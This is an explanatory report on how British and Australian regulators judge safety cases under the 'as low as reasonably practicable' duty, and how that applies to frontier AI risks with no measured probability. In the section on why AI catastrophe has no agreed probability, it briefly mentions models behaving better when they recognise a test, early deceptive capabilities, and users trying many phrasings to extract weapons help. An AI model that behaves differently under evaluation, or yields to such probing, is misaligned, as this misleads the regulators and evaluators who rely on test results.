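# How regulators accept or reject safety arguments about AI risks that cannot be measured

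## What does it mean for a regulator to accept a safety argument?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In several dangerous industries, a company must write one before it may run its plant, and a government regulator must decide whether the argument is good enough. Britain regulates nuclear power stations and offshore oil and gas installations this way. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have become interested in doing the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People fear catastrophic accidents from these systems, but nobody has measured how likely such accidents are.

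*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show safety by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to think through how their own plant might fail. The turning point for Britain's offshore industry was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that regulations set goals and that every installation have a safety case.

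### Fixed rules and goals

A numerical limit on a worker's radiation dose is a fixed rule, and two inspectors who compare the same dose record with it should reach the same answer. The general duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is a goal. Employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", but they work out how to do it. Safety specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and mean much the same thing.

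In a goal-setting regime, the law states the outcome a company must achieve, and the company chooses and justifies the means. The company with this duty is called the duty holder. Offshore, the duty holder is usually the installation's operator or owner, and for frontier AI it would usually be the developer.

The inspector, the regulator's official who assesses the safety case, cannot determine by measurement whether a company has met a goal-setting duty. A British nuclear site licence, for example, requires an "adequate" safety case, and sensible people could disagree about what is adequate. The inspector therefore has discretion, the legal term for freedom to choose between several lawful decisions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, lets its inspectors look beyond strict compliance to a company's incident history, its co-operation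 and the wider public interest. But ONR believes it has no lawful authority to weigh the need for decarbonisation or for "keeping the lights on". In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised legislation to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner's widow sued over his death in the collapse of an underground roadway. Timber supported only half the length of the section in question. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

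Under Lord Justice Asquith's test for such a claim, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the measure out only if there is "a gross disproportion between them" and the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure whenever its benefits exceed its costs. Write C for the sacrifice, B for the value of the harm that the measure would prevent, and k for a factor greater than one. The company must then adopt the measure unless

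C > k × B.

No statute or judgment fixes k. ONR records that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggested values at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher ones. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by HSE, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples. It treats spending £1 million as grossly disproportionate if it spares five staff bruised knees, but obviously proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. The test does not consider whether the company can afford the measure.

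The formula depends heavily on the accident probability used to calculate B. Suppose an accident would do £1 billion of harm, and a safety measure would cut its yearly probability by nine tenths for twenty years. If that probability starts at 1 in 10,000, the measure prevents an expected £1.8 million of harm, and with a factor of ten the company must install it unless it costs more than £18 million. If the starting probability could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the ceiling on required spending could be anything from £180 million to £180,000, which is too wide a range for the calculation to be useful.

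Britain's ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative and reduces it to two questions: what more could the company do, and why should it not do it? A cost-benefit calculation may support the answer, but ONR does not accept one on its own. Usually no calculation is needed, because inspectors can rely on relevant good practice. This means the controls that a regulator recognises as normally enough to meet the duty in similar circumstances, which can fall well short of the best in use. A company may depart from such practice if it can show that its own approach controls the risk at least as well.

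Relevant good practice does not fully cover new technology. In these cases, HSE expects the company to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, identify what else would reduce the risk, and presume that it will take those measures too unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Frontier AI is in roughly this position. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues described the methodology for AI safety cases as early-stage, with best practices not yet established.

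Some risk remains after a company meets the ALARP duty, and HSE warns its staff that this risk will sometimes lead to harm. ONR also treats meeting the duty as separate from whether society should tolerate the risk at all. A company may have done everything reasonably practicable and still run a plant whose risk ONR classes as unacceptable.

The gross disproportion test is disputed. The Supreme Court's 2011 judgment in *Baker v Quantum* called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Nail (2025) quotes that passage with approval in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*; Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for a change. The government's nuclear taskforce then recommended, in Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), simply asking what is proportionate to the level of risk. In March 2026 the UK government more cautiously undertook to define "grossly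 disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, after a consultation meant to preserve the existing level of protection. It aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

### Consent, stop orders and enforcement

A regulator can consider the same safety argument before an activity starts, while it is going on, or after something has gone wrong, and it has different powers at each stage.

Permissioning is the requirement to obtain the regulator's consent before an activity starts. Offshore, nobody may operate an installation until HSE has accepted its safety case. Nuclear permissioning is divided into more steps, and ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) covers requests to commence, continue, modify or cease an activity. ONR uses hold points, which are stages in a project that the company may not pass until ONR agrees. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes two kinds of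 power behind them. "Primary" powers come from the 36 standard licence conditions, and ignoring one is a criminal offence. "Derived" powers come from the company's own written procedures and have no statutory force, although ONR can use its primary powers if the company disregards them. ONR sometimes imposes hold points on construction, before any radioactive material is present, because a design choice made then can rule out a safer option later. Buhl and colleagues see a similar use for safety cases in AI, where a developer could write one before beginning a training run as well as before releasing a model.

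Under permissioning, an undecided regulator can withhold consent and the company has to wait, but an activity already under way continues until the regulator intervenes. ONR can direct a nuclear licensee to stop an activity, and the licensee may then resume it only with ONR's formal consent.

In enforcement, the regulator examines what the company has already done. Enforcement often follows an accident, but a breach is enough, because the ALARP duty covers the mere possibility of foreseeable harm. If a company operates offshore without an accepted safety case, HSE usually starts with an improvement notice, which formally requires the company to correct the breach, and its inspectors should also consider prosecution. In court, the company would have to produce evidence that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, and the judge's decision on that question would override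 the regulator's.

### The legal meaning of acceptance

Accepting a safety case is a permissioning decision, and it commits the regulator to less than "acceptance" suggests. HSE's instructions to offshore inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, state that acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe".

HSE's legal adviser supplied the criteria. The safety case must contain the facts that the regulations call for. On major accident hazards there must be no evidence on the face of it that the company is breaking health and safety law, apart from trivial matters, unless the case includes a plan to put the breach right. And the company's demonstrations must not be deficient. A demonstration is deficient if:

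- the management system it describes is unlikely to ensure compliance with the law;
- the audit arrangements are unlikely to do their job;
- the work on identifying hazards and assessing risks is weak enough to undermine the decisions that rest on it; or
- further measures to reduce the risk are reasonably practicable.

For most of these criteria, the inspector looks for signs that the company's arrangements will fail and does not have to be satisfied that the company will comply. HSE reads "demonstrate" in the regulations as "show" rather than "prove". Acceptance is based on what the company has written, including clarifications and amendments made during the assessment, and involves no verification. HSE therefore treats an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious contravention.

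HSE wrote those instructions for the 2005 regulations, which now apply only to internal waters such as estuaries. New regulations replaced them in the territorial sea and on the continental shelf in July 2015. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015) covers the new regulations.

ONR describes its own decision similarly. Its inspectors sample the evidence and judge whether the company's assertion that it is safe to proceed is adequate. For some proposals, ONR can simply notify the company that it has received the safety case and intends no formal action, which implies that the company may go ahead. Permission may therefore follow months of specialist assessment, or a decision that the proposal did not warrant any.

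The company remains legally responsible for keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable after the regulator accepts its safety case. It must also revise the safety case as knowledge and conditions change.

Accepting a safety argument does not require a number. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, describes the regulator's task as deciding "if a case for safety has been made". It also notes that the new regulations had dropped the specific requirement for quantified risk assessment. HSE insisted that it was not lowering the standard. Companies would still use numbers where appropriate, and someone would have to judge when they were.

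Critics of safety cases think that acceptance can create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for AI but concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. Buhl and colleagues say the reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. This is more demanding than HSE's instruction that information that appears sufficient on its face is normally enough.

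### Why AI catastrophe has no agreed probability

Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety case for an AI model, in which a risk is unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year. The figure is only an example, but any such target is difficult to confirm by experience. If a system has a yearly accident probability p, the chance of seeing no accident in n independent years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true probability is below p, a regulator would need enough accident-free years to bring that chance under 5%. This takes about 3/p years, or 30 million years of operation for a target of 1 in 10 million.

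Nuclear engineers also lack a long record of catastrophes. They partly make up for this by combining the recorded failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies into an estimate for the whole plant. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects this kind of analysis for complex, high-hazard facilities. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for an AI model.

An AI system also changes after the assessment, as developers train it further and users find better prompts or connect it to new software tools. The illustrative safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from these changes. Once the system has improved by that much, the developer must write a new case.

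Unlike a pump, which breaks down without anyone trying to break it, an AI system also has users who want it to fail. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon can try a thousand phrasings and keep the one that works, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the failure rate under attack.

Tests may mislead, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in deployment. A good result would then reveal little about how the model behaves in use. Buhl and colleagues already saw early signs of deceptive capabilities in the systems of 2024. Experts offer probabilities of catastrophe, but these are opinions, and there is no accepted method for resolving their disagreements.

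### Two possible errors

A regulator who has to decide in these conditions may accept an unsafe system or reject a safe one.

Accepting an unsafe system mainly harms people outside the company. At a power station or on an oil platform, they are workers and neighbours. With AI, they could be anywhere. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic" for damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer would suffer too, but it cannot pay out more than it owns, so the victims would bear most of a loss that size.

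When a regulator rejects a safe system, the company pays first, through lost revenue and useless safety measures, and customers and the public pay later. The UK government makes this complaint about nuclear power in Britain, which has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995. The government's example is the Office for Nuclear Regulation's target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The target is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The government believes this target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades that don't benefit health.

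The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers distrust this framing. In *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), they accept that the present system causes delay and uncertainty, but argue that where failure could be catastrophic, caution is "a foundational principle" of the law and ministers should not treat it as mere inefficiency. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken approval, since the company can add controls or evidence and apply again. The company mostly loses time, though for a nuclear power station that can mean years in which the country burns gas instead.

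## How do inspectors decide that a safety case is adequate?

A British nuclear inspector first judges whether the company has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and then considers what the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) should do. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives the fullest public account of this procedure. If the company has met the ALARP duty, ONR normally grants permission. If it has not, the inspector works out how far it falls short and what other factors are relevant, and ONR may still grant permission. ONR must record the judgement about the duty separately from those other factors.

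Inspectors mainly refer to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, a long list of expectations about engineering, analysis and management. The current edition dates from 2014, and in July ONR issued a draft replacement for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Under the draft, inspectors choose which principles to apply, since one written for power reactors may make no sense at a fuel plant. They should also give more weight to the overall balance of safety than to strict compliance with every principle.

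### Relevant good practice

The inspector starts with relevant good practice. Such practice has no basis in statute, but courts are likely to find the regulator's view of it persuasive, and ONR ranks its sources by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice rank highest, because a company prosecuted after ignoring a relevant code must show that it complied with the law by other means. Regulators' published guidance comes next, then standards from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then unwritten practice well established in an industry.

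An inspector reviewing a forty-year-old plant compares it with the standards a new design would have to meet today, including those written after the plant was built. The company lists the gaps and must close each one unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. Rebuilding an old plant usually costs far more than designing a new one properly, so ONR accepts that older facilities may meet the ALARP duty at a higher risk than new ones.

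When a company points to what other plants do, ONR looks for evidence that the practice is still relevant and considers whether those plants adopted it for safety reasons. ONR also ranks the ways of controlling a hazard. The best is to remove it, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn. After that, ONR prefers designs that tolerate faults, then passive protection, automatic systems, systems that need a person to act, and finally measures that only limit the damage.

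For everyday hazards, following good practice is usually enough. The people who wrote the standard have already weighed cost against risk, and the company need not repeat this if its circumstances are close enough to those the standard was written for. But where an accident would be severe or the standards do not quite fit, good practice is only the starting point. ONR then expects the company to set out all its options, consider the safest first, and record why it rejected those it did not choose. A frontier AI developer would therefore need to do more than point to what its competitors do.

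### The three regions of risk

The inspector also considers how large the risk is. HSE published a framework for this in 1992, in a document on nuclear power stations, and extended it to other industries in 2001. The framework has three regions:

- **Unacceptable** risks are too high even by the standards of dangerous work such as mining or offshore fishing.
- **Tolerable** risks are ones that society will live with for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone is controlling them properly and reducing them where possible.
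- **Broadly acceptable** risks resemble those of crossing the road or taking a train.

HSE put the upper boundary of the tolerable region at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It put the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both.

ONR turned this framework into nine numerical targets, each of which looks at the risk from a different angle. Some concern radiation doses in normal operation and others concern accidents. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. These are the values for fatal accidents:

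| Yearly risk from radiation accidents at a site | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Most of these numbers are not legally binding. Companies must meet a few Basic Safety Levels because they repeat the dose limits in the Ionising Radiations Regulations. ONR describes the other targets as policy guidance for its inspectors. No statute requires a nuclear risk to be tolerable. ONR regards a missed Basic Safety Level as a strong sign that the company has not reduced the risk enough, but it still has to make that case under the ALARP duty.

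Inspectors use the targets to decide where to spend their time. If a plant exceeds a Basic Safety Level, ONR expects urgent action and considers shutting the plant down. ONR lets the plant continue only if the company can show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan for the longer term. Shutting down would not remove the danger at some plants, such as stores of radioactive waste. If the level is a legal dose limit, the company has to get back under it.

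If the claimed risk is below the Basic Safety Objective, the inspector checks that the claim is credible and generally does not ask for further safety improvements, although the company's legal duty continues. ONR reserves this lighter treatment for activities that are not new, novel or complex. A new technology would therefore get fuller scrutiny even if its estimated risk were low.

### The ALARP judgement

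Most nuclear activities fall in the tolerable region, where the inspector's decision depends on whether the company has shown that it could not feasibly reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost, given the size of the risk. Engineering arguments may be enough to show this. For complex, high-hazard plants, ONR expects a probabilistic analysis, which should expose weak points in the design as well as produce numbers.

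If the company compares costs with benefits, ONR decides case by case whether the disproportion between them is "gross", and it has "not formulated an algorithm" for this. It starts from the factor of 10 suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry for high risks.

The company may count lost profit as part of the cost of a measure, but it may not inflate the figure. If it can do the work during a planned shutdown, ONR lets it count only the profit lost on the extra days. If an accident would have effects beyond the site, the benefit of the measure usually includes avoiding clean-up costs and wider economic harm as well as deaths.

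Here is a simplified example. A safety measure costs £2 million and removes a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an accident kills 100 people. The plant will run for another 30 years. If we value each death averted at £2 million, and ignore clean-up costs and any discounting of future benefits, the measure is worth

100 × £2 million × 1/10,000 × 30 = £600,000.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure, because it costs more than three times its benefit of £600,000. With a factor of 10, however, the company must spend up to £6 million, so the measure is compulsory. If the yearly chance were only 1 in a million, the benefit would fall to £6,000 and the ceiling on required spending to £60,000, and the company would not have to install the measure.

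The verdict changes at a yearly probability of about 1 in 30,000, and nobody knows whether the true probability of an AI catastrophe is above or below such a threshold. The verdict also depends on the factor chosen. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, a factor of three would set the ceiling at £1.8 million, and the company could decline the measure. At 1 in a million, it could decline the measure unless the factor exceeded 333.

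A real inspector would consider more than this calculation. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 100 people is ten times ONR's Basic Safety Level. In the region above that level, ONR assumes that further improvements are very likely to be practicable, and it excuses a company from making one only if the cost is very highly disproportionate to the safety benefit. A chance of 1 in a million falls in the tolerable region, but the company still could not use its calculation alone to reject a measure that counted as relevant good practice. However, the inspector needs a probability to place the risk in either region.

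### Uncertainty

When the evidence is uncertain, ONR's inspectors try to understand where the uncertainty comes from, how large it is, what could reduce it and how it might affect the decision. They discuss it with the company and with ONR's specialists in other disciplines, and bring in outside experts if necessary.

ONR expects the safety case to rest on several independent and diverse arguments, so that the case does not fail if one of them is wrong. It also expects companies to err on the side of safety in their data and assumptions. If the strength of a steel component is uncertain, for instance, the analyst should assume a value near the bottom of the plausible range.

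But overly cautious assumptions can lead to the false conclusion that nothing more is worth doing. ONR gives the analysis of severe accidents as an example. If analysts assume that a containment building will fail whatever happens, a device that helps it survive looks useless. ONR prefers realistic estimates in such cases. These can miss a "cliff edge", where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences disproportionately worse, so analysts should also test different assumptions. Where reasonably practicable, the company should consider reducing the uncertainty through research or better data.

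The draft principles of 2026 let inspectors concentrate on the hazard (what could go wrong and how badly) when it is high or the risk is poorly understood. Companies should also show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactivity. This means showing either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. If a company claims that a sequence is extremely unlikely, ONR still wants evidence of extremely low frequencies as well as the engineering argument. ONR drops the numerical framework altogether only for security, because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences.

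### Permission despite a shortfall

The inspector may conclude that the company has not reduced the risk as far as it should. ONR ignores a negligible shortfall. For a larger one, the inspector considers the size of the shortfall, how high the risk is and how well the company controls it. ONR states that it may still grant permission if refusal would be disproportionate to the shortfall. It then works with the company to correct the shortfall while the activity goes ahead.

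Old nuclear waste facilities show why a regulator might want this freedom. Some hold radioactive material in conditions unsuitable for long-term storage. Removing the material raises the risk for a while, but if it stays, the building continues to decay and fewer options remain. Controls that would normally count as good practice may take so long to design and install that waiting for them makes things worse. In these cases, ONR will consider short-term risks above a Basic Safety Level, unless that level is a legal limit.

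The inspector also considers the company's record, including earlier enforcement and any deliberate rule-breaking for commercial gain. Under ONR's enforcement model, these factors can make the regulator's response tougher but not more lenient, even if the company has a good record.

Strategic factors, as ONR calls them, can count in either direction. They include the public interest, the protection of vulnerable groups such as children and hospital patients, relevant government policy, and effects on other sites. For example, stopping work at one site might increase the risk at another, which no single company could address. It is not obvious how to separate relevant government policy from the national considerations that ONR believes it may not weigh, such as maintaining the electricity supply.

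Companies sometimes include such considerations in the safety case, under names like "holistic ALARP" or "programme ALARP". ONR asks them to make these arguments separately, because most of them fall outside the duty in the 1974 Act. The separation also lets later readers of the record see whether ONR thought the company had met its duty, or thought it had not but let it proceed for other reasons.

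ONR's procedures require management to review an inspector's decision, and someone with delegated authority must approve it. In its enforcement guidance, ONR also tells inspectors to ask what a reasonable person would expect of ONR in the circumstances, and whether they could justify the decision at a later public inquiry.

### A duty to accept in Australia

Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has less freedom at the final stage. It puts a lead assessor in charge of each safety case, with specialists to help. They assess the three parts that the regulations require: a description of the installation, a formal safety assessment that identifies what could cause a major accident and the controls against it, and a description of the management system that keeps those controls working.

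NOPSEMA must accept a safety case that is appropriate to the installation and its activities and complies with the regulations. If NOPSEMA is not satisfied, it must give the operator a reasonable opportunity to revise and resubmit the case. The Australian rules have no equivalent of ONR's later stage, in which an inspector who finds a shortfall can weigh it against the wider public interest.

NOPSEMA must accept a safety case that it finds adequate, but deciding whether a case is adequate still takes discretion. An assessor has to judge whether the case is "appropriate" and whether the controls reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Courts can review how NOPSEMA reached its view.

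### The 2026 revision of ONR's principles

ONR began to review its Safety Assessment Principles in 2025, and the review soon became part of a political argument about over-caution. The Nuclear Industry Association (2026) links the review to three of the Fingleton taskforce's recommendations: simpler safety cases, a government definition of tolerable nuclear risk, and guidance that does not turn into fixed rules. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, also wrote to industry and regulators, asking whether the people responsible for managing risk were properly equipped and empowered to make proportionate judgements.

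ONR's (2026) consultation document proposes renaming the numerical targets "risk indicators" and merging two of the nine. The Basic Safety Objective would become a "Regulatory Focus Level", to make clear that it is for directing ONR's attention and is not a target for companies. Under the proposal, inspectors should not seek further safety improvements once a plant meets this level. Under the current, softer wording, ONR will only "generally" not spend resources on seeking them.

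Some of the values also change. For members of the public, the threshold for radiation from normal operation rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. The government had blamed the old figure for expensive upgrades with no health benefit. For employees who do not work directly with radiation, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts a year. ONR bases the new public threshold on likely doses around nuclear sites, on existing and modern designs, and on how accurately anyone can measure such small doses. The thresholds for accidents that the design must withstand rise fivefold on the site and tenfold off it.

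The draft does not change the values for fatal accidents. The Basic Safety Level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is still 1 in 100,000 a year, and the lower threshold is still 1 in 10 million. So far, the revision relaxes ONR's treatment of small radiation doses much more than its treatment of catastrophic accidents.

That could change, because the government's response to Fingleton promised an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry should interpret the tolerability framework, and ONR intends to update its own framework once the panel reports. As Wangmo reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026), the think tank Centre for British Progress found in September that some of the government's promised clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late. That month ONR also published a policy on relevant good practice,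 which allows inspectors to draw on practice from outside the nuclear industry.

ONR planned to publish the new principles in summer 2026, then moved the date to December. It said it might revise the principles again if some topics needed more time. The final text did not appear to be out by 5 December.

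## What do inspectors do when the risk cannot be estimated?

Without a believable accident probability, an inspector cannot say which region of risk a plant falls in, or compare the cost of a safety measure with its benefit. British nuclear inspectors already face this problem in security, where the danger comes from people who plan around the defences, and in safety-critical software, where it comes from design mistakes that nobody has found yet. Frontier AI presents both kinds of danger.

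### Nuclear security

ONR considers deliberate attacks "not amenable to numerical risk estimation". Its inspectors instead make a qualitative judgement about the government's current assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, the nature of the material and the facility, and the harm an attack could do.

Companies at civil nuclear sites need ONR's approval for a security plan. Until 2017, the rules largely prescribed what the plan should contain. ONR then introduced its Security Assessment Principles, which ONR (2023) calls the world's first outcome-focused framework for regulating nuclear security. The current edition, ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022), has ten fundamental principles, covering subjects from leadership and culture to cyber security, guarding and emergency response. For physical protection, the procedure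 runs roughly as follows:

1. The company works out what an attacker could steal or sabotage. The category for theft depends on the amount and form of the nuclear material. For sabotage, the company looks for "vital areas", which may contain no nuclear material at all, such as the systems that cool a reactor.
2. These categories determine the outcome that the defences must achieve. The worse the consequences of a successful attack, the more demanding the outcome.
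3. The company designs defences to deter, detect, delay and respond to attackers, including insiders. ONR describes typical arrangements for each outcome, but the company may propose something else if it can show that it works.
4. The company checks the defences against the "design basis threat", a government document that describes the attackers a site must be ready for. The checks range from modelling an attacker's route on paper to mock attacks on the site.

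With a design basis threat, nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is. The government specifies the capabilities of the attacker a company must be able to defeat, and the inspector judges whether the company could do it. Analysts may still estimate the chance that an attack along a particular route would succeed, but that is much easier to study than the chance that someone will attack.

Cost also counts for less than it does in safety. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a company's argument that it can miss the required outcome because an ageing plant will soon close and an improvement would be poor value.

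The security plan resembles a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence. In it, the company must identify where its analysis is optimistic or uncertain, and make up for the uncertainty with cautious assumptions. ONR decides how much of the plan to sample based partly on its confidence in the company's leadership and in the company's process for writing plans. ONR expects companies to protect that process from tight deadlines, commercial pressure and incentive schemes, which can lead to poor plans.

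Some defences, such as searches and the response of armed guards, are hard to analyse on paper. ONR accepts performance tests for these if the sample is large enough, covers the range of real conditions and is periodically reassessed.

A weakness of this approach is that a real attacker may be more capable than the one in the government's document. The government reviews the document every year and revises it every three years, and ONR expects emergency plans to cover attacks beyond those it describes. The public also cannot tell whether ONR has set the right standard or applied it consistently, because ONR withholds, for good reason, the annexes that define the categories and outcomes.

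Regulators still write detailed guidance when they regulate by outcome. *BEIS ONR New Internal Guidance Security Assessment Principles SyAPs*, a government document on the cost of the change, lists 32 technical guides, totalling 526 pages, for 31 companies at civil nuclear sites and a few carriers.

### Quality of production and independent checks

Pumps and valves wear out more or less at random, so a spare usually works when the first one fails. Software fails when an input triggers a design fault, so a spare copy given the same input is likely to fail too. Engineers also cannot give software the usual safety margin. A beam that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load, but a program that handles a difficult input may still fail on an easy one.

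For these reasons, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to rely mainly on engineering evidence, with statistics in support. A company has to pass a two-part test if it claims its software will fail fewer than about three in ten of the times it is needed. In practice, the test applies to almost any software that contributes much to safety.

ONR calls the first part "production excellence". The company must show that it followed current standards for design and quality management, starting from a complete and unambiguous specification. It must also test every function of the system, and the testers should not be the people who designed it.

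The other part is "independent confidence building". A team independent of the suppliers examines the finished product, preferably with different methods from the suppliers'. The team reviews the design process and the testing, and analyses the source code without running it. For the most critical systems, someone should also translate the machine code back into a form that can be compared with the specification, in case the tools that produced the code introduced an error. A reactor's main safety system might then run on site for twelve months before the plant starts active commissioning.

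If the independent team finds many faults, ONR treats them as evidence against the production process, which has probably left similar faults elsewhere. Besides correcting the faults, the company must re-examine that process and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. If the production process has a known weakness, the company must do extra work aimed at that weakness, and it may not also count that work as an independent check. A strong result in either the production process or the independent checks can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound.

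ONR asks for less evidence when the software matters less to safety. For the least critical systems, published results from an accredited test house may be enough to support the claim that the software was produced well.

ONR currently accepts no claim that a single computer-based safety system has less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing when it is needed, however good the evidence. It would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved enough to justify it.

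When no reliability data exists, ONR expects a case-by-case analysis. The company should examine all the relevant scientific and technical issues, review precedents from comparable situations, obtain an independent assessment if the system is complex, and revisit the analysis periodically as knowledge improves.

### What failure-free testing can show

The calculation for accident-free years also works for tests, if each trial is independent of the others. To be confident at level 1 − a that the probability of failure per trial is no higher than p, a tester needs n trials, enough to bring the chance of passing them all, (1 − p)ⁿ, down to a. For small p, that takes about

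n = ln(1/a) / p

trials without a single failure. For a probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, ln(100) is about 4.6, so the tester needs about 46,000 trials.

| Failure probability to exclude | Trials for 50% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 7 million | 30 million | 46 million |

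ONR wants 95% to 99% confidence when it judges the system itself. It may accept 50% when the figure is only an input to a risk model of the whole plant, because such models usually use best estimates.

The formula is valid only under strict conditions. Testers must choose the inputs at random, in proportion to how often each kind will occur in real use. The system must start every trial in the same state and in the configuration it will have in service. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each response was correct, which ONR describes as a challenge even for reactor software. The method applies only to systems that act when called upon, such as emergency shutdown systems, not to those that run continuously.

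If the software fails a trial, the company must correct it and test the new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. The earlier version's successes are therefore weak evidence about the corrected program. Corrections also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are usually removed first. In test data from one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

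Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone should believe after a run of perfect operation. If the observer starts with no information about the program and sees no failures in t₀ hours, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before there was an even chance of another billion hours without failure.

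An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but then most of the observer's final confidence comes from that earlier trust rather than from the test. In the simplest version of the model, each hour of operation without failure adds one hour to the median time to failure that the observer expects. An observer who expects a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must therefore have expected 999,000 hours before it.

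That initial trust could come from the developer's record, but a short record is weak evidence. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded on all of its first n projects, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

Independent teams can write several versions of the same program, so that one version catches another's mistakes. This helps, but in experiments the versions failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may leave out important facts about the real world. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence helps somewhat but still cannot show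 that a system is ultra-reliable. Engineers might build such a system and not know it until people had used it for a very long time.

Inspectors may accept the software on other grounds. The aviation standards of the time set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this provided far less assurance than was needed. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

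The alternative is to design the whole plant so that its safety never depends on software being that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cited Britain's nuclear industry as an example because its guidelines already had the 1 in 10,000 limit.

### The Sizewell B protection system

Britain's inspectors had to apply these ideas to Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in Suffolk. Its protection system has to recognise a dangerous fault and shut the reactor down. The design had a computer-based primary system and a secondary system without computers.

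The protection as a whole was supposed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. According to ONR, the figure was typically made up of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

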